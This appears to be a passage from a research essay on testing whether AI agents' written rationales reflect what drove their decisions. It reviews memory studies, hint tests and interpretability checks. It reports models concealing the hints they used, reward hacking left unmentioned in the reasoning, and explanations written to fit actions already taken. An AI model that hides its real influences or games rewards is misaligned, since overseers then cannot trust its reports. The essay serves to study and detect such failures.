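Neo4j, which sells graph databases, has published a working demonstration that records decisions, a snapshot of the circumstances, exceptions and escalations, with links such as `CAUSED`, `INFLUENCED` and `PRECEDENT_FOR`. An agent considers raising a customer's credit limit by $25,000, searches for similar past decisions, and recommends rejecting the request or passing it to a senior reviewer. Neo4j claims that with such a graph every recommendation traces back to specific precedents. But the agent's stated reasons here are the customer's own fraud flag and compliance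 rejections, a high-risk account, and her employer's risk rating. None is a precedent from another customer's case, so the example doesn't show that the search for precedents affected the recommendation.

Neo4j describes the search as comparing both the text of past reasoning and each decision's position in the graph, but the code it shows compares only the text. This search finds decisions that were justified in similar words. If an agent wrote those justifications and they were unfaithful, the search will group cases by their stated reasons rather than by what actually led to the decisions.

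Neo4j quotes Dharmesh Shah, chief technology officer of the software company HubSpot, who finds the idea "elegant and intellectually compelling" but thinks most companies are nowhere near ready for it. Forrester's *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* (2026) disputes that the idea is new, since many disciplines have long been building parts of such a graph. Neither Shah nor Forrester addresses whether agents make better decisions with a store of precedents. Experiments on agents' memory come closer to answering that.

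### Agents repeat what similar cases did

Xiong and colleagues gave three agents a starting set of cases and varied what the agents could add to it. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The table shows how often each agent succeeded:

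| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Everything it does | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Work that passes a check against the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Two of the agents performed clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following", in which an agent's output closely resembles a stored output when the new task closely resembles the stored one. If the stored output was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and saving the result gives later tasks another bad example.

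The resemblance alone doesn't prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. A further experiment with the driving agent shows more convincingly that the recorded cases influenced what it did. The researchers kept the retrieved cases but replaced the path recorded in each with the correct one. The agent immediately performed differently than it did with its own recorded paths, and where it had stored everything, the gap widened as the run continued.

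Checking against the correct answer substitutes for careful human review, and an operations team rarely has a reviewer to spare. The team has to judge from outcomes, which can be missing or ambiguous. Either the rollback of release 402 or the bank's recovery could have ended the errors in June, so an archive entry that reads "resolved by rollback" may give the wrong cause.

The quality of that judgement matters. Xiong and colleagues also deleted any case that the agent had used more than a set number of times with poor average results. When results were judged against correct answers, deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67%. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, partly because the model could misclassify good cases as bad.

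The deletions also give some evidence about surface similarity. On the health-record tasks, the deleted cases resembled the new tasks about as closely as the retained cases did, so the similarity score couldn't have separated the two groups. But the agent's output resembled the outputs in the deleted cases much less. A record of how later decisions turned out when the agent relied on each case separated the groups better, and an incident archive could keep such a record.

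### Cases whose reasons have expired

A precedent that was correct when the agent stored it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, simulated an agent that publishes software and other items and remembers which ones have passed verification. In one history, a library passes because it uses a component signed with a valid key. Many conversations later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and later still asks the agent to publish the library. The agent remembers that the library passed verification, but that memory doesn't include the key.

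When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. The researchers' alternative, Tether, saves each verdict with the exact versions of everything it depends on. This applies the idea behind truth maintenance to an agent's memory. Before the agent reads a verdict, the software checks its dependencies. If any of them, direct or indirect, has failed or has a newer version, the verdict is no longer shown as a pass, and the agent usually checks again. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of such items.

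Tether also made 37% fewer verification calls than an agent that checked everything (2.54 per request compared with 4.05). But the memory of separate facts needed only 1.08, so Tether's safety requires more checks than an agent would make if it trusted its memory.

These results come mostly from synthetic histories in which someone states every dependency outright. When the dependencies came up in a different conversation from the verdict, the share of failing items that the agent published rose to 9.4% or 22.1%, depending on which came first. When a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both wrote the memory and acted on it, the share was 30%. Incident reports rarely list what a decision depended on, so a company that applied this method to an old archive should expect many missing links.

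For release 418, the equivalent of a revoked key might be a change of policy. Suppose that in August the company began requiring a database engineer's approval before anyone rolls back a release that includes a migration. The archive still shows that the duty engineer alone approved the rollback of release 389 in May, but that is no longer a precedent for who may approve a rollback. What happened to the payment records is still good evidence. If each case stores the version of the runbook that applied, the software can mark the approval as outdated and keep the outcome as evidence.

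Some of those marks will be unnecessary. Tether calls for a new check whenever there is a newer version, so it withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct.

### The agent's own decisions as support

If the same agent handled the June incident and had release 371 in its context, its decision to roll back release 402 was not independent of the earlier one. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the agent may simply have copied the earlier decision. An operator who reads "releases 371 and 402" will still naturally count two supporting cases.

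The outcome of the June rollback is still new information, because the agent didn't control whether the errors would stop. A sensible rule is therefore to count observed outcomes and ignore how often the agent has made the same choice. Even outcomes can mislead if the agent always chooses a rollback, because the archive will then contain no incident in which the team waited and the errors stopped by themselves.

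*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) also describes how a mistaken rule drawn from past cases can return after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent follows the stored rule "if errors follow a release, roll back" for months before someone deletes it. When the agent then reviews its history, which is full of rollbacks after releases, it may infer the same rule again.

The researchers compared agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it with agents that stored the guidance for reuse. The tasks were simulated household chores and online shopping. The agents that discarded their guidance succeeded more often in all four combinations of model and task. The largest gap was 54.7% to 26.7%, and the smallest was 96.0% to 92.7%. This is good evidence that storing guidance can hurt performance. The evidence that deleted errors return is weaker, because the researchers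 found only an association between faulty rules and later ones.

Gupta and Garg present the same loop as an advantage, because every automated decision adds another precedent to the graph. To avoid counting decisions that derive from the same case as independent precedents, each record should name the earlier cases and rules that were in the agent's context when it decided. An operator could then see that ten rollbacks all trace back to one decision in March. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou keep such a list in their analysis, and it remains after the rules themselves are deleted.

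### Cases picked to fit

Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2005), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, observe that whether two cases seem similar can depend on the outcome someone wants. Lawyers are expected to argue for the similarities that help their clients, and a judge also hears the other side, but an operator usually hears only the agent's argument.

The trace can reveal some selective searching. A search for "payment errors after release" could find rollbacks that failed, while a search for "rollback resolved payment errors" targets cases where a rollback worked. The trace can also show that the agent retrieved the cases only after writing its recommendation.

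Running a neutral search first proves little, since the model can still choose the two most convenient cases from a fair list. The legal program HYPO avoids this by finding the best cases for each side. BankXX, a later legal program, counted further cases as adding little once a side had plenty. An operations tool could do something similar by always searching for similar incidents in which the proposed action failed, whether or not the agent requests them.

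### The precedent-swap test

A tester can check whether a precedent influenced the agent by reversing the precedent's recorded outcome in the context and rerunning the decision. Removing the whole case is a cruder test, because it also removes the case's other details. An early example of the cruder test involved SIROCCO, a program that analysed ethical problems in engineering. Rissland and colleagues report that its developer measured what past cases contributed by running the program with and without them.

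For release 402, the tester might change "errors returned to normal after the rollback" to "errors continued after the rollback; the cause was an expired certificate". The rest of the saved context must be consistent with the new ending.

Reversing an outcome can make a report read oddly, so a second version of the test replaces the precedent with an incident that is just as similar to the current case but ended differently. The control is a replacement that ended the same way as the precedent. If the control also changes the recommendation, the agent is reacting to some detail other than the outcome.

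As with duplicate records in the removal test, the tester should also change both precedents together. These hypothetical results compare the operations agent with one that does rely on precedent:

| What the context says about the two precedents | Operations agent | Agent that relies on precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Both rollbacks worked (original) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Only the rollback of 402 worked | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
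| Neither rollback worked | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Two other similar incidents; both rollbacks worked | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Two other similar incidents; neither rollback worked | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Neither rollback worked, but those errors began before the release | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The effect of the recorded outcomes is the difference between the first and third rows:

$$P(\text{rollback}\mid\text{both worked}) - P(\text{rollback}\mid\text{neither worked})$$

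The swap result is 0 for the operations agent and 0.85 for the other. The removal test had already shown that the operations agent never recommends a rollback without the engineer's message, even with both incidents in its context. The precedents were therefore not enough to produce the recommendation, but they might still have been necessary. The swap showed no sign that they were, so the agent's sentence about them falsely attributes the recommendation to them.

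The last row of the table tests whether the agent compares the cases or just copies their outcomes. A rollback can't be expected to fix errors that began before the release, so those failures are weak evidence about release 418, and a careful agent should disregard them. An agent that recommended a rollback in only 3 of 20 runs here would be reacting to the word "failed".

Two of the memory experiments are in effect large-scale versions of this test. Xiong and colleagues replaced the recorded outputs in retrieved cases, and Wang, Wu and colleagues changed which stored verdicts read as passing. The agents' behaviour changed in both experiments, which is a reason not to assume by default that a precedent has no influence. An agent may just as easily follow a precedent too closely, and the operator then needs to know whether the precedent was worth following.

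If the swap shows no influence, the display can still include the incidents, since the operator may find them useful. It should then label them "similar cases" and note that they did not affect the recommendation.

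## Testing whether the written rationale reflects how the action was chosen

The removal and swap tests, which change the agent's inputs, showed that the engineer's chat message produced the rollback recommendation and that the two precedents did not. Other tests focus on the model's own text. A tester can plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it, damage the reasoning and see whether the action changes, or check whether the decision follows from the stated reasons. What the results mean depends on who wrote the rationale and when.

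### Who writes the rationale, and when

| Writer | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| The acting model, before it acts | The full context | Whether the action will match the text |
| The same model, afterwards | The action, and as much of the context as the software still supplies | Anything the software has dropped since |
| A second model shown the action | Whatever the software passes on | The first model's internal computation, and the rest of its context |

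Only text written before the action can influence it, so most experiments study the chain of thought.

A model asked for its reasons afterwards has only the text to work from, like the person in the whiteboard analogy of Levy and colleagues. If the operator asks "why did you recommend a rollback?", the model rereads the context and writes a likely answer rather than remembering its reasons. If the earlier context is still there, the model can at least recompute what it computed before. But if the software has since shortened the conversation and dropped the engineer's message, the model can't cite that message. The context also now contains the recommendation, which makes the model more likely to justify it.

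Rationales written to fit an action already chosen can become common. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, the software had the visible rationale rewritten to fit the action in 11% of decisions and left it blank in another 16.2%, so about 13% of the rationales that other agents could read were written this way. Mismatches between action and rationale were especially likely when the model was close to undecided. Most agents don't draw their actions separately from their written answers, but any product that asks for a reason after the action should record that the reason came afterward.

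In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026), a control program tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation, and at each step a separate language model wrote one sentence explaining the adjustment. The language model saw the latest reading, the program's demand estimates, the forecast and the direction of the adjustment. It never saw the quantity the program minimized when choosing, so it could only guess why the program had chosen one adjustment over another.

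Raval and colleagues gave each of three explainers 20 cases in which the program had moved generation the wrong way although its planner had a better option. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong move in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The prompt told the explainer to leave out the mathematics and "explain why the agent chose" the action, which implies that the action made sense. The researchers didn't try a neutral wording, and they have no full record of how they picked the cases. The models were also old by 2026. The result shows what happens under a common kind of prompt, but it can't be used to estimate how often explainers fail in general.

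In another test, they added 600 megawatts to each demand reading for ten steps, which shifted the program's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations mentioned that the data might be wrong. The explanations may still have been faithful, since the program did act on the false estimate they cited, but they gave the operator no warning. The shift was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and the researchers didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it.

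A company that attaches a second model to its operations agent should be clear about what it wants from that model. If asked to explain why the agent recommended a rollback, the model will probably produce a good case for one. The company could instead ask whether the evidence supports a rollback. That review may be more useful, but it still won't reveal how the agent chose.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

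*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the main test for whether a rationale omits something that influenced the answer. The researchers biased a model toward a particular answer, for example through the worked examples in its prompt. The model chose that answer more often, but its chain of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the bias.

Later researchers turned this into a standard procedure, often called the hint test:

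1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint}}{\text{switched to the hinted answer}}$$

The third step matters because a model that ignores a hint has no influence to report.

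In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used the procedure to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write long working text before they answer. The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The models' unfaithful chains of thought were longer than their faithful ones, so the detail in a rationale is not evidence that it is complete.

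Chen, Benton and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results modestly increased how often the models acknowledged using hints, but the gains then levelled off. They also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, in this case the hints, instead of doing the task as intended. Training made the models use the hints more, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

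This makes sense, because rewarding the answer doesn't train the model to report the shortcut. An operations agent trained only on whether incidents get closed might likewise learn to follow whatever the duty engineer suggests without learning to say that it did so.

### Repeating the hint test on newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, some released in early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints and switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint rather than just mentioning it, and found that 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate.

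| Hint | What the model read | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag beside the question gives the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | Someone took this answer from the answer key database | 79.4% |

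The sixth hint moved the target answer to the first position. Young left it out of the comparison because it changed few answers and added no text for a model to cite.

The two lowest rates are the most relevant to operations agents, because the engineer's "Probably 418 again" resembles the expert opinion and an agent's memory of its own past rollbacks resembles the consistency hint. The models more often acknowledged hints that suggested cheating. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found a similar contrast in DeepSeek-R1 on logical puzzles, where it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave the same way, they may be least likely to acknowledge a colleague's tip when it is right, and operators will then learn little about how much the agents rely on tips.

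Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. The higher rates for newer models therefore don't show that models have become more open.

The choice of judge alone can change the result. Young also scored the same responses with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the expert's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many models evidently mentioned the professor without making it clear that the professor's opinion had decided their answer. The same problem would arise with release 418 if the agent wrote "the duty engineer suspects 418" and then argued from the error graph. A keyword search would count the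 message as disclosed, but an operator would still believe that the agent had chosen 418 because of the graph.

Young found an even larger gap between the chain of thought and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer, and short answers leave out most of the working. Either way, an operator who sees only the agent's final message may miss an influence that the agent mentioned in its chain of thought.

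On multiple-choice questions, a model may also switch to the hinted option by chance. The test then counts its explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the hint had no influence. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly and adding hints that point to a specific wrong answer, which the model is unlikely to reach without the hint.

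### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

The hint test shows whether the reasoning leaves something out, but not whether the stated reasoning affected the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for that effect in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by changing the reasoning before the model answered. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

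In the first test, researchers cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence of six as it does after all six, the other five probably had no influence on the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Sensitivity to cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
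| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Broad exam (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The last column would be 0 if the model gave the same answer no matter how early the researchers cut off its reasoning. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, compared with less than 10% on the easy science questions. The logic problems show that reasoning can influence answers without improving them.

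The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and switched its answer from 7.2% to 4.67%. This shows that its answer depended on the written calculation. Across the eight sets of questions, the results largely matched those from cutting the text.

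The researchers also ran two tests for reasoning that the written text doesn't show. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the model was no more accurate than when it answered without reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from the extra processing time. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a code hidden in the phrasing.

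Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on reasoning when it can answer the question without it. In simple addition, the same model also relied on its reasoning less when the sums were easier.

These results are from a 2023 model whose reasoning averaged four sentences. The models in Young's study typically wrote between about 800 and 3,800 tokens (words or parts of words), and developers had trained them to reason at length. The percentages may not apply to models like these, but the same tests do. For release 418, a tester can cut the agent's working text at several points and ask for a recommendation each time. If the agent recommends a rollback in 20 of 20 runs before it has written anything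 about the error graph, its analysis of the graph didn't produce the recommendation.

Written reasoning can affect an answer and still leave out what prompted that answer, so a change in the answer when the reasoning is cut doesn't prove the reasoning is faithful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't independently observe the model's internal process, and that each test rules out only one way for the reasoning to be unfaithful.

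### When a hint works through the reasoning without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. Any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out, and the hint may be one of them.

They first ran the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then ran other tests on the failures. In one, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. So in a few settings, most of the reasoning that had failed the hint test still affected the answer, but in most settings only a minority did.

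Next, they asked whether a model that leaves out the hint once would mention it on another attempt. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ responses that gave the hinted answer. If $c$ of those acknowledge the hint, the chance of finding at least one acknowledgement among $k$ of them is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. With the professor hint and 16 responses, this reached about 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or visual markers, more attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was incompleteness.

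The 90% figure is consistent with a model that rarely acknowledges the hint in any single response. If a model did so in 13% of its responses to every question, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 responses would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. An operator normally reads only one response, and about seven times in eight it would not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava treat the steady rise with $k$ as evidence against occasional, random acknowledgement, but random acknowledgement would also produce a rise. The flat results for the other hints are more informative because they suggest that the models almost never mention some kinds of influence.

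The finding does suggest an easy check. A tester can replay the release 418 decision 16 times and list every reason that appears in any of the working texts. If the engineer's message appears in two of them, the tester can then run the removal test on it. If the message appears in none, it may still have influenced the decision.

Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect it has directly. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes in each case, and $p_h$ the probability that it gives the hinted answer. The average effects are:

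$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

To measure the indirect effect, the tester removes the hint from the question but keeps the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. If the hinted answer is still more likely than it was before the hint was added, the hint influenced the answer through the reasoning. With the professor hint, this happened for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning contained no mention of the hint.

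The same test on the operations agent might produce these hypothetical results:

| | Reasoning written without the message | Reasoning written with the message, but not naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's message absent | 0 of 20 rollbacks | 12 of 20 rollbacks |
| Engineer's message present | 7 of 20 rollbacks | 20 of 20 rollbacks |

The direct effect is 7/20, or 0.35, and the indirect effect is 12/20, or 0.6. They needn't add up to the total effect of 1. After reading the engineer's guess, the agent writes an analysis that focuses on the release and neglects other causes, which makes a rollback more likely. The analysis influences the action, so it isn't an empty rationalization, but it reads like an independent investigation even though it is the product of a guess. A second agent that received only this analysis would adopt the engineer's guess without knowing that anyone had made one.

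The disagreement is therefore partly about what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava are right that reasoning can affect the action without mentioning a hint. But an operator needs an explanation to name what produced the action, and reasoning that omits the hint doesn't meet that standard.

The judge used in the experiments also often misidentified acknowledgements. A check showed that only 36% of those it reported were real, and that it found only 31% of the real ones. The conclusions held when the researchers repeated the ellipsis test on reasoning that contained no words from the hint. Two larger models gave broadly similar results on part of the study.

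### Whether the decision follows from the stated reasons

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) uses poker to test separately whether an agent does what it says it will do and whether that stated action follows from its own reasoning. Poker suits this because a program can estimate the player's chance of winning and compare it with the pot odds, which are the amount the player must pay to stay in divided by the pot including that payment.

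The agents usually acted as they said they would. Wang had them write their decision on a separate line before acting. The action contradicted that line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although DeepSeek wrote the line in only 62% of its responses.

A program that instead searched the same agents' free text for phrases such as "should raise" found contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of this apparent unfaithfulness was measurement error, because players often mention several options before they choose one, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program often picked the wrong one. An operations agent should likewise put its recommendation in a fixed field, so that software doesn't have to guess it from prose.

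For the second question, Wang had the agents write out their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule and the decision. In one case, Haiku wrote:

| Line | Haiku's entry |
|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.42 |
| Pot odds | 0.167 |
| Rule | Fold if the chance is below the odds; raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05; otherwise call |
| Decision | Call |

The rule requires a raise, because 0.42 is well above 0.217, but Haiku explained that the hand had only "marginal strength". Haiku misapplied its own rule like this in 11.3% of the decisions Wang could analyse, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1%. Wang didn't run this test on Flash-Lite. The test compares the agent's decision only with what the agent wrote, so the result doesn't depend on whether the rule is good poker.

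Nearly all of Haiku's misapplications (99.5%) were too cautious, whereas arithmetic errors would probably have made some decisions too cautious and others not cautious enough. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the misapplication rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Simply putting a rule in the instructions was less effective. Flash-Lite made the choice Wang's reference program recommended in 49.3% of decisions with the rule in its instructions and 55.9% without it.

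Haiku's remark about marginal strength may have been the real reason for the call. If so, the text as a whole was fairly candid, and would mislead only a reader who assumed that the rule had decided the matter. Consistency between the text and the action also doesn't show how the agent reached its decision, because an agent that writes "call" and then calls may simply be repeating its last line.

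Still, this check takes little compute because it needs no replays. The operations agent can write the error rate, the runbook's threshold, the rule and its recommendation in separate fields, and software can compare them. If the agent writes "4%", "1%" and "roll back above the threshold" but recommends waiting, the software should request an explanation from the agent before the operator sees the recommendation. If the agent has a good reason, such as doubt about the migration, the operator needs to see it.

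### Whether stated reasoning counts as an explanation

Researchers draw different conclusions from these experiments. Some think written reasoning is informative when the model can't do the task without it. Lanham and colleagues' results support this view, since the reasoning had the most influence on algebra and the least on questions the model could already answer. The view also suggests that hint tests show reasoning at its least informative, because a hint supplies the answer and the model has little need to work anything out. An operations agent that compares five logs to find a slow memory leak may depend on its notes much more than one that has just read "Probably 418 again". But an agent that needs its notes can still leave things out of them, such as where it got its first suspicion.

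Levy and colleagues argue that reasoning text is working state, not an explanation. They compare it to a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. To reach 42, the program has to store 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, but that list doesn't show the formula. The program would work just as well if it added ten to each number before storing it and subtracted ten before using it, but then anyone who read the stored numbers as Catalan numbers would be wrong.

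The first half of this argument holds for any model, because a list of intermediate results never shows all of the work that produced them. The second half, that the model uses a private code, is a possibility, but the rewording test is evidence against it, at least for one model in 2023. If that model had used a private code, changing the words should have lowered its accuracy. Incomplete notes can still be useful, because an engineer who finds a 6 where the 5 should be has found a fault, whether or not the notes explain anything.

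*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) examines what evidence would justify saying that a language model has explained a human decision. It distinguishes predicting the decision, writing a plausible rationale for it, and identifying what actually produced it. A model could do the first two without the third. Wang therefore asks researchers to state exactly what they claim to explain, and to show that a model that only writes plausible rationales would fail the test they use.

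That requirement also works well for agents. A company can give a second model the release 418 context and the recommendation and ask it to write a rationale. If reviewers rate this rationale as highly as the agent's own, their ratings are not evidence that the agent's rationale is faithful, because the second model had no part in the decision.

A more favourable view is that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. Mayne and colleagues' finding supports this view: a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, and a model that was inventing a plausible story, with no special information about itself, would struggle to achieve that. By Wenshuo Wang's standard, this is still prediction and not explanation. But operators need explanations largely to predict what an agent will do, so this is useful to them if the test cases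 vary the right things. For example, a rationale that mentions only deployment timing may predict the agent's behaviour well until a colleague blames a release that the timing rules out.

For now, the working text is more useful for suggesting what influenced an action than for confirming an influence or ruling it out. If the agent writes that it is relying on the engineer's message, the operator has good reason to suspect that the message affected the action, and can confirm this with a removal test. If the agent doesn't mention the message, that is very weak evidence that the message had no effect. The strength of this evidence depends on the model, its training and the kind of influence, so a company can't rely on a published rate or on last year's measurement. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that reasoning had become a less reliable signal in its newest model, so a company has good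 reason to repeat these tests whenever the model behind an agent changes.

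## Checking explanations against the model's internal computation

The removal test showed that the operations agent recommends a rollback only when its context contains the duty engineer's message, "Probably 418 again, can we roll back?" That message contains both a diagnosis and a request. One agent might accept the diagnosis and conclude that a rollback will stop the errors, while another might just comply with the request. Both would recommend a rollback with the message and ask for diagnostics without it, so the test can't show which kind of agent this is. If an engineer later blamed an expired certificate but still asked for a rollback, only the second agent would recommend one.

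A tester could tell these two agents apart by splitting the message in half. But they can run only so many tests, and different computations can always give the same results on all of those tests and different results on other inputs. Looking inside the model can rule out some of these computations and suggest which test to run next.

### Activations, features and interventions

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and its layers update these numbers in sequence. Attention heads move information between tokens, and other parts of the model process the information at each token.

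Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that often match a recognizable concept, such as Texas or "a number ending in 5". They label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, so the label is a human interpretation and may be wrong.

An intervention changes an activation while the model is running. Researchers can weaken a feature, strengthen it or replace it with another. Reading an activation can show that the model holds some information, but researchers need an intervention to show that the information affects the output.

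*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output token and how they affected each other. It describes a replacement model, in which parts of the original are replaced with more interpretable components trained to approximate them (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*). Because the replacement is only approximate, a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening in the original.

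### A causal check, step by step

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled the capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested the first explanation roughly as follows:

1. Work out what the explanation implies. If the model goes through Texas, replacing Texas with another state should change the capital.
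2. Find a candidate. The graph contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin".
3. Label the features before intervening, so that the results can't influence the labels.
4. Weaken features and see what else changes. Weakening the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital.
5. Replace the candidate. The researchers took California features from the same sentence about Oakland and put them in place of the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento".

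The last step is the most convincing because the explanation predicts a specific new answer. Damaging a model can easily change its output, but is unlikely to make it name the capital of California. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Checking the internal computation can support a model's stated reason. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and had Haiku suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't named. When the researchers weakened the model's preeclampsia features, the most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder disorders that the model had also represented. The diagnosis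 had therefore influenced the suggestion, consistent with the model's explanation. In another case, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain because it could indicate an immediate threat to life, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether that reason had influenced the suggestion.

For release 418, the equivalent check would be to find a representation of "the errors began after the release" and replace it with one of "the errors began before the release". If the agent still recommended a rollback, it would have falsely attributed its recommendation to the timing of the errors.

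### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools. The attribution graph showed something else:

| | Computation in the graph | Haiku's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| Size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92 | Carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
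| Result | A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 | 95 |

The model ran the first two lines of the computation in parallel and then combined them. Its explanation is partly right, because the method it described and the one it used both rely on a memorized sum of 6 and 9. But the explanation includes carrying a 1, and the graph shows a rough estimate of the total instead. The researchers found the same features active when the addition problem was part of the conversation in which Haiku explained itself.

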